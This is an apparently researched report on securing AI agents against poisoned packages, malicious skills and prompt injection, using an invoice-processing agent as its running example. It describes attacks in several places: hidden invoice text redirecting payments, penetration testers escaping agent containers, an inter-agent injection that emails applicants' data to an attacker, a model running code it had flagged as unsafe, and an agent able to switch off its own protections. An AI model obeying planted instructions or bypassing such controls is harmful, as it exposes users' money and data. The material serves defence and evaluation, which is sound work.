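### Scanning packages and skills

A scanner checks a package, model file or skill for signs of known flaws or malicious behaviour. Scanners that rely on databases miss anything nobody has reported. Eleven days after the dforge-mcp attack, for example, CloudSEK found no advisory for it in OSV or GitHub's database. Scanners that search the code for suspicious patterns can find unreported malware, but Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* acknowledges that the company's own scanner, GuardDog, works only when someone has written a rule for what the attacker does.

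Skills are harder to scan because the harmful part may be ordinary English. Bhardwaj (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, missed most of the malicious agent tools in one benchmark. Cisco warns in the documentation for its skill scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk".

Bhardwaj's alternative, SkillFortify, analyses a skill without running it, works out the most access it could use, and flags it if that exceeds the access it declares. The access level for each resource, such as files or the network, is none, read, write or admin. Bhardwaj proves that, within the paper's model of how skills behave, a skill that passes can't exceed its declared access. SkillFortify also produces a lockfile and a CycloneDX bill of materials.

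On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills that Bhardwaj assembled, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious skills the tool finds. With precision P = 1, recall R follows from

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2R / (1 + R) = 0.9615

so R is about 0.926. SkillFortify therefore found 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20.

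The proof doesn't rule out such misses, because a skill can do harm with access it has openly declared. The postmark-mcp server needed permission to send email, and used that permission to send hidden copies to an outsider. A proof of this kind would have treated those copies as permitted.

The evidence for tracking how information flows through a skill, the more advanced part of the analysis, is also weak. According to the paper's introduction, this tracking helps find attacks that pattern matching misses, but according to the abstract, it found no such attacks on this benchmark. The 250 detections are therefore evidence for the pattern matching, which has the same problem with new attacks as other scanners.

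A company also can't assume that SkillFortify would raise no false alarms on a real registry. It raised none on 270 harmless skills, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.1%. One scan that Bhardwaj cites confirmed 157 malicious entries among 98,380 skills, or 0.16%. At that rate, 100,000 skills would include about 160 malicious ones. SkillFortify would find roughly 148 of them but might also flag up to 1,100 harmless skills. People would then have to check many alerts to find each real problem, and the summit's participants already complained that dependency scanners raise too many alerts.

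### Loading the version that somebody audited

An audit only helps if the agent later loads what was audited. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system designed to ensure this. Several auditors review each new skill and vote on it. If they approve it, SIGIL stores the skill or its hash, the audit report and the permissions the skill may use in a registry where nobody can change a record unnoticed. The agent can load skills only through a special loader, which checks the skill against the registry and applies the permissions before any of its text enters the prompt.

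SIGIL would have prevented the Paperclip clones from turning malicious unnoticed. Their harmless first version might have passed the audit, but the setup instructions added on 11 July would have required a new audit. Ordinary pinning would also have kept those instructions from existing users, but SIGIL goes further by tying each version to a particular audit and making the check compulsory.

Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on 1,079 real skills and six kinds of attack:

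| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Openly harmful instructions, or harmful intent hidden in harmless-looking text | 97.6% accuracy |
| Publisher changes the skill after approval | 95.1% accuracy |
| Somebody alters the user's local copy | 100% accuracy |
| Skills that are harmless alone but harmful together | 90.2% of attacks mitigated |
| Dishonest auditors | Accuracy stayed stable with 20–40% of auditors colluding |

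A loader can reliably detect that a local file has changed, but it relies on the auditors to decide whether the original was safe, and they missed 1.5% of malicious skills in the tests. Skills that do harm only in combination are particularly hard to catch, because each can pass its own audit.

SIGIL requires auditors to deposit money, and they can lose some of it if they vote against the majority or if a later review overturns their vote. This discourages careless approvals, but it might also discourage the only auditor who has spotted a subtle problem from voting against the others. The design assumes that honest auditors hold most of the voting weight and that attackers can't replace the loader. It also needs AI companies to build the loader into their products, so the invoice company can't get the full benefit just by choosing a better registry.

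A verified skill, like a saved copy, can still download a program that its publisher later replaces. SIGIL's permissions could stop the download only if the auditors hadn't allowed it.

### Hosted models and remote tool servers

A customer using a hosted model or a remote tool server has no file to pin. Even if the provider published a hash, the customer couldn't confirm that the model or code handling a request matched it.

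Dated model versions are a partial substitute. Some providers sell a model under a name that includes a date and promise not to change the model behind that name. A company that uses a dated name avoids the updates that come with a general name such as "latest". It still has to trust the provider, and the provider will eventually retire the version. A dated name also does not protect against a reseller that quietly swaps in a cheaper model.

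The company can also run a fixed set of behavioural tests. For the invoice agent, these might include ordinary invoices, altered bank details and hidden instructions to pay someone else. If a changed model newly fails on a fraction f of such cases, a set of n independent tests has a chance of

1 − (1 − f)^n

of catching at least one failure. When f is 1%, 100 tests catch the change about 63% of the time, and 300 do so about 95% of the time. Such tests are unlikely to reveal a deliberate trigger, and the result applies only to the model that answered on that day.

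A company can tie its approval of a remote tool server to a hash of the server's tool descriptions. The agent software retrieves the full list of tools with their descriptions and parameters, puts it in a fixed order and computes a hash. It recomputes the hash whenever it connects or receives notice of a change, and blocks the server if the hash differs from the approved one. MCPShield, which Bhardwaj describes, already keeps hashes of tool-server configurations in a lockfile.

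Blocking only new tools would miss new instructions in an existing tool's description, but the hash would reveal the change. Neither method detects a change in the vendor's code that doesn't alter the descriptions. Some organisations at the summit were more cautious and blocked or tightly limited MCP connections by default.

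## Limits enforced while the agent runs

A poisoned package can pass every check before installation, and a remote tool server can change after the company has approved it. The damage depends on what the component can reach while it runs. The company can restrict that access in advance, but the restriction only works if an attacker can't bypass it or switch it off.

### Where an enforcement point belongs

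An enforcement point is the code that allows or blocks an action. Every action of the relevant kind has to pass through it. It also has to resist tampering and run outside the component it restrains, because code in the same process can usually change it. Computer scientists call an enforcement point with these properties a reference monitor, and usually add that it should be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

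Dehghantanha lists the parts of an agent system whose compromise would undermine everything else, including the sandboxes, the brokers and validators that handle tool calls, the software that stores and issues credentials, and the model's weights and system prompt. Including the weights and prompt seems inconsistent with the survey's advice to treat the model as an untrusted code generator. For an agent that handles money, it's safer to follow that advice and assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker.

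| Placement | What it can judge | How an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training or prompt | The meaning of a request in context | Misleads the model, or runs code that never consults it |
| The framework's process | The details of every tool call, including calls to built-in tools | Runs code in the same process and switches the check off |
| A gateway between the agent and its models or tools | The content of the requests that pass through it | Uses a tool or connection that bypasses the gateway |
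| The operating system or network | Files, processes and connections, whichever code asks for them | Does harm through a permitted file or connection |

Operating-system and network rules come closest to the ideal, but they work with little information about what an action means. A network rule can allow a connection to the accounting server, but it can't verify that a payment sent over that connection is genuine. A check in the framework can examine the payment's details but is easier to disable, so an agent needs both kinds of control.

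Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made 949 attack attempts on each of five models with no outside defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. But they were fixed in advance, and the paper cites a large test in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. Resistance to planted instructions also doesn't protect against malware in a package, which can run without influencing the model.

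*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool-call checker that developers can install in the agent's framework as a library or at a gateway as a proxy. The library covers the agent's built-in tools but runs in the agent's process. The proxy runs outside that process and needs no changes to the agent's code, but it misses built-in tools whose calls never leave the agent.

### Isolated execution

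A sandbox limits what a program can do even if an attacker fully controls it. Developers often build one from a container, which gives a program its own view of the machine's files and processes. To confine a tool server, a company can take these steps:

1. Run the server in its own container, under a user account with few permissions.
2. Make the files read-only, except for one working folder.
3. Pass in none of the host's credentials or environment variables.
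4. Restrict which requests the server can make to the operating system.
5. Cap its use of memory, processor time and disk space.
6. Delete the container and its data when the task ends.

A container without these restrictions can be a weak barrier. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026) describes two commercial products that IBM Research's testers attacked in 2025, an assistant that fixed bugs in GitHub projects and a platform for building agents. Both products ran their tools in containers, and in both cases the testers gained control of the container from outside.

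The testers could use the bug-fixing assistant's container to reach cloud storage that held copies of customers' repositories. The platform's container held security certificates, the addresses of internal services, and data left over from earlier sessions. The platform's model identified the code the testers requested as possibly unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let users run their own code without involving the model.

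The bug-fixing assistant's developers had assumed their existing cloud security would be enough. Its monitoring didn't flag the attack, because the commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had access to the assistant's source code, though they argue that a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information. Still, the results are a reason to ask vendors for details. Most products in the AI Agent Index document no sandbox or virtual machine, and a buyer can't tell from the word "sandbox" alone which files and networks the agent can reach.

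### Credentials held by a broker

A credential broker is a separate program that keeps keys and tokens away from the agent. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The framework asks the broker to enter an invoice, without supplying a token.
2. The broker identifies the process that sent the request and checks whether that process may enter invoices.
3. The broker adds the accounting token and sends the request to the accounting server.
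4. The broker returns the result without the token.

Some services don't work with this arrangement because the agent's own software has to log in. For these services, the broker can issue a token that works for one purpose and expires within minutes. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours. A 15-minute token might have expired by then, although an attacker who automates the test can use a token within seconds.

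A short token lifetime also doesn't help while the malware is running, because the malware can request another token from the broker. The broker prevents the attacker from stealing a long-lived credential to use elsewhere, but it can't distinguish permitted requests made by the agent's legitimate code from those made by malware in the same process.

Giving each user a separate credential limits the damage further. Errico and colleagues point out that if a whole company shares one token, the logs show every action under the same identity. Replacing a leaked shared token also means changing every employee's settings, so the company may delay replacing it.

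### Restricting outbound connections

An outbound allow-list blocks every network connection except those to approved destinations. Each component needs its own list. The invoice agent's small extraction model needs no network access, while its gateway library only has to reach the hosted model. The host machine or the network should enforce these lists so that a library in the agent's process can't edit them.

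This would have made both IBM tests harder, because the testers controlled the containers through connections to their own outside server.

The entries on the list have to be narrow, because approving a large cloud-storage service may also let the agent send files to an attacker's account on that service. Approved tools can also carry data out. Errico and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious support ticket, looks up private records in a database and sends them out by email. Each connection is legitimate, but the agent links systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly.

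Even a tool that only reads web pages can leak data, because the agent can put a secret in the address it requests. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested planted instructions that told agents to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool. The attack worked in 85 of 168 attempts against undefended agents. Restricting only the tools for writing and sending would not stop it.

### Tool permissions and arguments

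Tool servers often offer far more tools than an agent needs. GitHub's official MCP server has more than 90, according to Errico and colleagues, including one that deletes files. A company should allow only the tools that a task requires and block the rest by default.

It can also replace general tools with narrow ones. Errico and colleagues suggest, for example, a tool that returns the revenue for a given month instead of one that accepts any database query. The invoice agent's payment tool could accept a supplier number, an order number and an amount, but no bank account number. The accounting system would look up the supplier's account, so hidden text in an invoice couldn't redirect the payment by supplying a different account number.

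When a tool runs a program, the framework should pass each argument separately instead of using a shell. This change stopped most of the attacks in the ClawHub study.

Passing arguments separately isn't enough if the program itself is too powerful. The bug-fixing assistant allowed only listed commands, rejected some dangerous options and blocked output redirection. But two ordinary utilities on the list had little-known features that could start other programs, and IBM's testers used them to run their own commands. Avoiding the shell would not have prevented this. The assistant needed tools that could do only its specific jobs, and a sandbox in case one of them did more.

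Detailed permissions are also easy to get wrong. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its rules applied at several levels, including the whole system, an agent, a session and a tool, and users had to understand which rule took priority. An automatic audit can miss a rule that is valid but doesn't do what the user meant. OpenClaw's main session also ran outside a sandbox by default and could change the program's settings, so in theory a planted instruction could make the agent turn off its own protections.

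### Approval for irreversible actions

Approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, deleting, publishing or sending a message. The software should pause the action and show the exact payee, account and amount it will use, rather than the model's summary. The approval should expire if any of those values changes. For payments, approval should happen in the accounting system, where malware in the agent's process can't fake it.

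IBM's testers found a much weaker form of approval in the bug-fixing assistant. Its developers told them that a user who tagged a GitHub issue for review was "consenting to any and all actions" by the agent. But an attacker could hide instructions in the issue's formatting, so that the assistant read them in the raw text while the user couldn't see them on the web page. A user who tagged what looked like an ordinary bug report had agreed to let the assistant read it, but had not approved what it did next.

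### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or other tool output. It writes a Python program to carry out the request.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program calls a tool, the interpreter stores the result in a variable that the planning model never sees.
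3. If the program needs to interpret some text, a separate "quarantined" model reads it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where every value came from and can check the values against security policies before each tool call.

For the invoice agent, the program might fetch an email, extract the details, find the purchase order and enter the invoice if the amounts match. Hidden text in the PDF can't add a payment, because the quarantined model that reads the PDF can't change the program. But the text can make that model return a false amount or account number. A false amount might match the order and lead the program to enter an invoice it should have rejected. To protect the account number, the company could add a policy that accepts only numbers from its own supplier records.

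In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent divides each task among specialised agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it, even with no security policies turned on.

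All the remaining successful attacks exploited a gap in protection between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent copied the database text into a message asking another agent to post a summary on Slack. Although every agent was using CaMeL correctly, the second agent's planning model treated the whole message, including the database text, as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker's address.

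The fix is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models.

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On another benchmark, with 112 professional tasks, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL is therefore becoming more practical as models improve, but a business would still notice the drop.

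### Progent

Progent lets the agent plan as usual and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as who may receive a message. Progent first applies the rules that forbid calls, and it blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, but by then planted text may have influenced it. Progent therefore compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

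A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An automated logic solver, which doesn't use a language model, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If the new policy allows even one such call, it needs approval.

Suppose the invoice agent starts with permission to read email and look up purchase orders. After it reads an invoice, Progent can automatically limit the lookup to the relevant order. If hidden text causes the model to request permission to change a supplier's bank details, the solver detects the added permission and Progent prompts for approval.

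Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent's model and the rule writer. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Task completion changed little on either. In these tests, Progent automatically granted every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. When people reviewed the AgentDojo requests, no attack succeeded, though reviewers in a security test are probably more alert than busy office workers.

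*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent. Only Progent still stopped nearly all attacks when they could adapt.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because it checks only tool calls, relies on correct rules and allows updates that may loosen its limits. The approval step addresses the last problem only if the person approving is careful. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent doesn't cover harmful text. For example, it wouldn't stop the invoice agent from telling a manager that a fraudulent invoice looked genuine. It also can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

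### Tests with smaller models

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues tested both designs on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them much smaller than the leading hosted ones. They also tested CapLite, their own alternative.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 (16.7%) | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 (4.9%) | 63,400 |
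| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 (0.1%) | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent and CaMeL both depend on something the model writes. A mistake in Progent's rules can let an attack through, whereas a mistake in CaMeL's program usually keeps the task from running. One model failed to produce a working program for CaMeL in 68% of cases. A larger model isn't necessarily safer with Progent. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest.

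CapLite uses ordinary code to derive its rules from the tool descriptions. Before the model reads any outside text, it must choose every action that changes something, and CapLite allows an action only if details such as the recipient and amount appear in the user's request. The invoice agent gets those details from suppliers' emails, so CapLite would have to ask a person about almost every invoice.

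Xu and colleagues were comparing their own system with its rivals, so an independent test would be more convincing. Their results also can't be compared directly with those for GPT-4o. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some of AgentDojo's planted instructions overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill. This makes completion rates during attacks misleading, but it doesn't affect the rates in the table, which come from runs without attacks.

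CaMeL and Progent's library version control what a misled model can do. They do not defend against a malicious package, which runs in the same process and can read the credentials directly and make its own network connections.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) argues that an agent can break a rule through a series of actions that each look acceptable. In one example, which involves no attacker, an agent managing a mobile network repeatedly moves a little capacity away from the emergency service. Each change passes its own check, but together they leave the emergency service unable to recover within the required time.

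Suppose the invoice company lets its agent pay invoices of up to €1,000 without approval. Hidden text leads the agent to make 20 payments of €900 to one supplier. Each is below the limit, but the total is €18,000. The company can prevent this with a running total. If S is the amount already paid to the supplier that day, a is the next payment and L is the daily limit, the system allows the payment only when

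S + a ≤ L

With a daily limit of €2,000, the first two payments go through and the third needs approval. The accounting system should keep the daily total, because if two copies of the agent each kept their own, they could together pay twice the limit.

Many harmful sequences of actions are harder to capture with a numeric limit. An agent's job may include reading a supplier's bank details and sending emails, but the agent shouldn't email those details to a stranger. Lotfi and Karim write that existing runtime checks evaluate each action in isolation from earlier ones. That's true of a simple list of permitted tools but less so of CaMeL, which tracks where the data in a message came from.

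The paper sets out problems for research and contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often agents cause harm this way. But it gives companies a reason to write down limits for a whole task or day as well as for single actions. People have to think of those limits in advance, because a monitor can only enforce rules that someone has written.

### The invoice agent with a poisoned gateway library

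Suppose the invoice agent installs a malicious version of its gateway library. In the original design, the library shares a process with the framework and can read all four of the agent's credentials. The host allows connections to any address, so the library sends the credentials to the attacker. The attacker can then log in to the accounting system from another computer and schedule payments without using the agent.

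Now suppose the company had arranged the system differently:

1. The gateway library runs in its own container, with a separate Python installation and no credentials.
2. A broker holds all four credentials. The gateway container can only ask it to forward requests to the hosted model.
3. The framework runs in another container. It can ask the broker to fetch email, look up orders and enter invoices.
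4. These containers can connect only to each other and to the broker. They can't reach the cloud service that issues access tokens to the host machine.
5. The skill's script runs in a third container, which has no network access and which the company deletes after each use.
6. The accounting token can enter invoices but not pay them. A person approves each payment in the accounting system, which uses the bank account on file.

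| Target | All secrets in one process | Separate processes and a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | All four, usable from anywhere until the company replaces them | None directly |
| Files | Everything the agent's user account can read | Those in the gateway container |
| Prompts and replies | All, and the library can send them anywhere | All, but the library has no direct way to send them out |
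| Hosted model | Unrestricted use with the stolen key | Use through the broker, up to a spending limit, while the malware runs |
| Invoices | The attacker can enter false ones directly | Forged replies can make the framework enter false ones |
| Payments | The attacker can schedule them | A person has to approve them |
| Rest of the machine | Anything the user account can reach | Only through a flaw in the container system, the broker or the framework |

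The most serious remaining risk is that the framework relies on the gateway for the model's replies, so the library can forge a reply that proposes any tool call the framework is allowed to make. A forged call might enter a false invoice for a believable amount, and a busy employee might approve it. The payment would go to the supplier's existing account, so an attacker who doesn't control a real supplier would gain little, but the company could still lose money.

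The library can still read every invoice that passes through it, and may find an indirect way to send the contents out. For example, some model providers offer web tools that run on their own servers. The library could request one and put bank details in the address it asks the model to visit, so the broker should reject requests that turn on web tools the agent doesn't need. The library could also make the framework copy private information into an invoice comment that the supplier can see.

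The separate design also makes recovery easier. The company can replace the gateway container and check the invoices that the agent entered while the malware was running. In the original design, it has to replace every credential and search the whole machine for anything the attacker left behind.

### The gateway as a target

The broker in this example protects against a compromised gateway library, but attackers who compromise the broker itself get all four credentials. The central gateways that many companies use have the same weakness. Errico and colleagues, who work for technology vendors, recommend sending all traffic between agents and tool servers through one gateway. This lets a company apply the same rules everywhere and keep complete records, but anyone who breaks into the gateway may see everything and obtain many keys at once, as the LiteLLM attacks showed.

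Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 50 agents, each with its own credentials and a 2% chance of losing them in a year. On average, one agent a year loses its credentials. If a gateway holds all the credentials and has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the average falls to 0.25 agents a year, but a compromise affects all 50 at once. On average, fewer agents lose their credentials with a gateway than with separate storage if the gateway's own risk is lower than that of a single agent.

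The company could use five gateways, each serving ten agents. If each gateway has a 0.5% annual risk of a break-in, the average loss stays at 0.25 agents a year and a single break-in affects only ten agents. But the chance of at least one break-in a year rises to about 2.5%, and the company now has five gateways to maintain.

A better solution is to keep the credentials away from the software that does the most complicated work. A gateway that translates requests for hundreds of models needs a lot of code and many dependencies. The broker can be much smaller, since it only has to recognise the sender, check a few fields and add the right key. Poisoning the gateway would then expose prompts but not keys. The broker would still be a valuable target, so it should have as few dependencies as possible, and very few people should be able to change it.

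If a central gateway fails, it can also stop every agent. Errico and colleagues recommend running spare copies of the gateway and deciding in advance whether agents should continue without its checks. The invoice agent should stop until the gateway is back, because an invoice can usually wait an hour.

### Delay, maintenance and approval fatigue

Errico and colleagues aim for a gateway whose delay users don't notice, but they give no measurements. If the checks added 20 milliseconds to each tool call, a task with 50 calls would take one second longer. That would hardly matter for an agent that processes invoices, but it might for one that answers customers in real time.

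CaMeL and Progent cost more to run because they make extra calls to a model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Progent used more than twice as many tokens as an undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than three times as many. Some of the extra tokens went to repeated attempts to repair faulty programs, so a stronger model might use fewer.

Maintenance is harder to estimate. Allow-lists need updating when a supplier changes its address, and permissions need reviewing when the agent gets a new task. CaMeL also needs the format of a tool's output before the tool runs, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool description. If a remote server changes its format, the agent may stop working until somebody updates the description.

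People who receive too many approval requests can start approving them without reading. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. At that rate, 1,000 updates a day would produce 60 requests, which would take half an hour to review at 30 seconds each. Real work may produce more requests than a benchmark, and the 6% figure doesn't measure how carefully people read them. A company can test this by occasionally sending harmless fake payment requests and recording how often people approve them.

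## Which party can apply which control

The invoice company controls the machine its agent runs on, so it could move the gateway library into a separate container. It couldn't have stopped attackers from uploading a poisoned version of the library to PyPI, and it can't retrain the hosted model.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and frameworks, outside services and users. It recommends giving each party guidance on the layers it directly controls. The table lists those layers for the parties that supply and run an agent.

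| Party | Can see | Can change | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Prompts and replies, and the account that sent the request | The model, its filters, and who may have an account | What the agent does with a reply; requests to other models |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | Its own training process, and sometimes download counts | The model before release, and later versions | Copies that people have already downloaded |
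| Package registry, model hub or skill registry | Uploaded files, publishers' accounts and downloads | Publishing rules, scans, and what stays available | Installed copies, and the access users give them |
| Framework maintainer | Its own code, and the problems users report | Default settings and new releases | Users' settings, altered copies, and when users update |
| Agent builder | The agent's code, prompts and list of components | Which components and versions the agent uses, and which tools it has | The inside of a hosted model or remote tool server |
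| Deploying organisation | Logs, network traffic and business records | Credentials, network rules, approvals and contracts | The code of closed products, and suppliers' own security |
| User | Requests, results, and whatever the agent displays | Which access to grant and which actions to approve | Hidden instructions, and steps the agent doesn't display |

One organisation can have several of these roles. The invoice company is both builder and deployer, and OpenAI supplies both the models and the framework for Codex.

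The party that notices a problem often can't fix it. PyPI could count the downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions and block new ones, but it couldn't remove the malware from anyone's machine. A model provider might notice an unusual payment request in a prompt, but only the company has the records to tell whether the supplier is genuine.

Some risks arise only when a company combines components from different suppliers. The Forum's brief cites Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The invoice agent has all three, since it holds bank details, reads email from strangers and can write invoice comments that suppliers see. No single supplier created this combination, so the company has to find it and remove or restrict at least one of its parts. It could, for example, let the agent read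 email only from known suppliers. That would delay the first invoice from a new supplier, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a known supplier's mailbox.

### Leaving a hosted model

A hosted provider can monitor an agent because every prompt passes through its servers. It can check requests for signs of an attack, look for suspicious patterns across an account's traffic, and ban the account by refusing its key. If the developer switches the agent to a downloaded open-weight model, the provider no longer receives the agent's prompts and can't monitor them. Banning the account doesn't stop the agent either, because the downloaded model doesn't need the provider's key.

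This applies equally to a careful company that wants to save money and to a criminal whose account the provider has banned. The ban may still slow the criminal down, since they have to find suitable hardware and may end up with a weaker model. If they rent the open-weight model from another company, that company can monitor them, but it sets its own rules and may not know about the ban.

Some safeguards, such as training to favour system instructions over text from strangers, are part of the downloaded model. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken that behaviour. The publisher can release a safer version but can't make people replace the old one.

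A company also gains some control when it runs its own model. The Forum's brief mentions classifiers that look for attacks in a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Normally, only the party running the model can read those values, so the company couldn't apply this check to a hosted model. Running the model also lets the company choose its own filters and avoid ones that block legitimate work, as commercial filters did when Hugging Face investigated its breach. However, the company would have to build and maintain these checks itself, and a small company may end up with none.

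Before switching, the invoice company should list the provider's safeguards it relies on and decide how to replace them. Its broker and accounting system would still enforce their limits after the switch, because those limits don't depend on which model proposed an action.

### Removing a framework's safeguards

An open-source licence lets users change the framework's code, and the framework runs on a machine they control. They can turn off a safeguard in the settings, delete it from the code, or install a copy that someone else has altered. The maintainer could add code to verify that the safeguards are intact, but users could delete that too.

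How much this matters depends on whom the safeguard protects. The invoice company has its own interest in keeping an approval step that protects it from fraud, so the main danger is that an employee turns the step off for convenience. The company can reduce that danger by putting the rule in the accounting system, where the employee can't change it.

A safeguard meant to stop an agent's operator from attacking other people is much weaker, because the operator may want to remove it. So other parties have to apply it at a point the operator doesn't control. A hosted model provider can refuse the request, PyPI can reject a malicious upload, and the intended victim can require a second login step.

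### Where to act first

One view is that controls belong upstream, at the registries and model providers that serve most agents, because a single change there can protect people who have never heard of the threat. For example, when npm stopped running installation scripts by default, developers benefited without rewriting their agents. Staufer and colleagues make part of this case by pointing out that evaluators can concentrate on the few model families behind most commercial products. Li and colleagues likewise want skill registries to deal with flaws in the skills' own code.

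Upstream controls are limited because registry operators don't know how people will use a component. A library that sends email may be harmless in a newsletter program but dangerous in an agent that holds bank details. Registry operators also can't fix a weakness in the agent itself, such as the shell tool in the ClawHub tests.

Others put more weight on deployment, where the components, credentials and task are known. *AgentCanary* (2026), an evaluation of agents in working software environments, provides evidence for this view. Its researchers gave eight open-weight models the same tasks in three frameworks and used the same language model to judge the results. The average security scores were almost identical, but those of individual models varied a lot:

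| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 43.8 |
| GLM-5 | 62.3 | 71.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher in OpenClaw, while GLM-5 scored higher in Hermes. A company therefore can't pick the safest model and the safest framework separately and assume they make the safest pair. Some of the differences may be due to chance or the judge's mistakes, but the results are a good reason to test the actual combination. The paper concludes that developers have to re-evaluate a model in the framework where it will run.

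The Forum's brief also recommends limits outside the model's reasoning, such as sandboxes and restricted tools, which planted text can't override. Deployers often have to set these limits. The Forum's members sell models, so they have an interest in deployers doing much of the work. Still, the argument is sound, and IBM's penetration tests support it.

Many deployers don't know how to set these limits, so Eykholt and colleagues favour secure defaults. They argue that attacks on agents have become too complex for typical developers and users, and that researchers should supply "plug-and-play" tools, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple API call.

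The agent-building platform they tested shows why defaults matter. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they saw it as a place for experiments and assumed customers would add safeguards before using their agents in production. But customers could publish an agent to a public address directly from the platform, so an agent could go into use without those safeguards.

Users can loosen a platform's defaults, and a mistake in a widely used sandbox would affect everyone who relied on it. A platform also can't know that the invoice company's suppliers rarely change their bank accounts, but it can require approval for such changes until the company decides otherwise. For a company with no security staff, that default is probably more useful than a long list of recommendations.

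### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of software and connected hardware. The official text on EUR-Lex places most of the duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

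| Event | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available |
| Severe incident | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within one month of the fuller notification |

An incident is severe if, for example, it can introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems. A poisoned release like LiteLLM's in October would qualify if its publisher counts as a manufacturer. But that release was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a manufacturer could meet the 24-hour deadline long after the last download. The reports are more likely to help with the clean-up and with warning authorities about attackers who move from one project to the next.

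Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty applies no matter when a product went on sale, even if the manufacturer no longer supports it. Manufacturers don't have to search all their old products for problems, but they do have to report any problems they learn about.

Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, take care that third-party components don't weaken their products, and keep a software bill of materials. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainer, deal with the flaw in their own product, and share any fix they have written. They must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

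These rules matter most for companies that sell agents. The invoice company built its agent for its own use and doesn't supply it to anyone, so it doesn't appear to be a manufacturer. A business that sold the same agent would be a manufacturer and would have to check the agent's open-source components, even if volunteers wrote them.

It is harder to tell whether a hosted model counts as part of the product. The Act treats remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. An independent company's model doesn't seem to meet that definition, even if the agent can't work without it.

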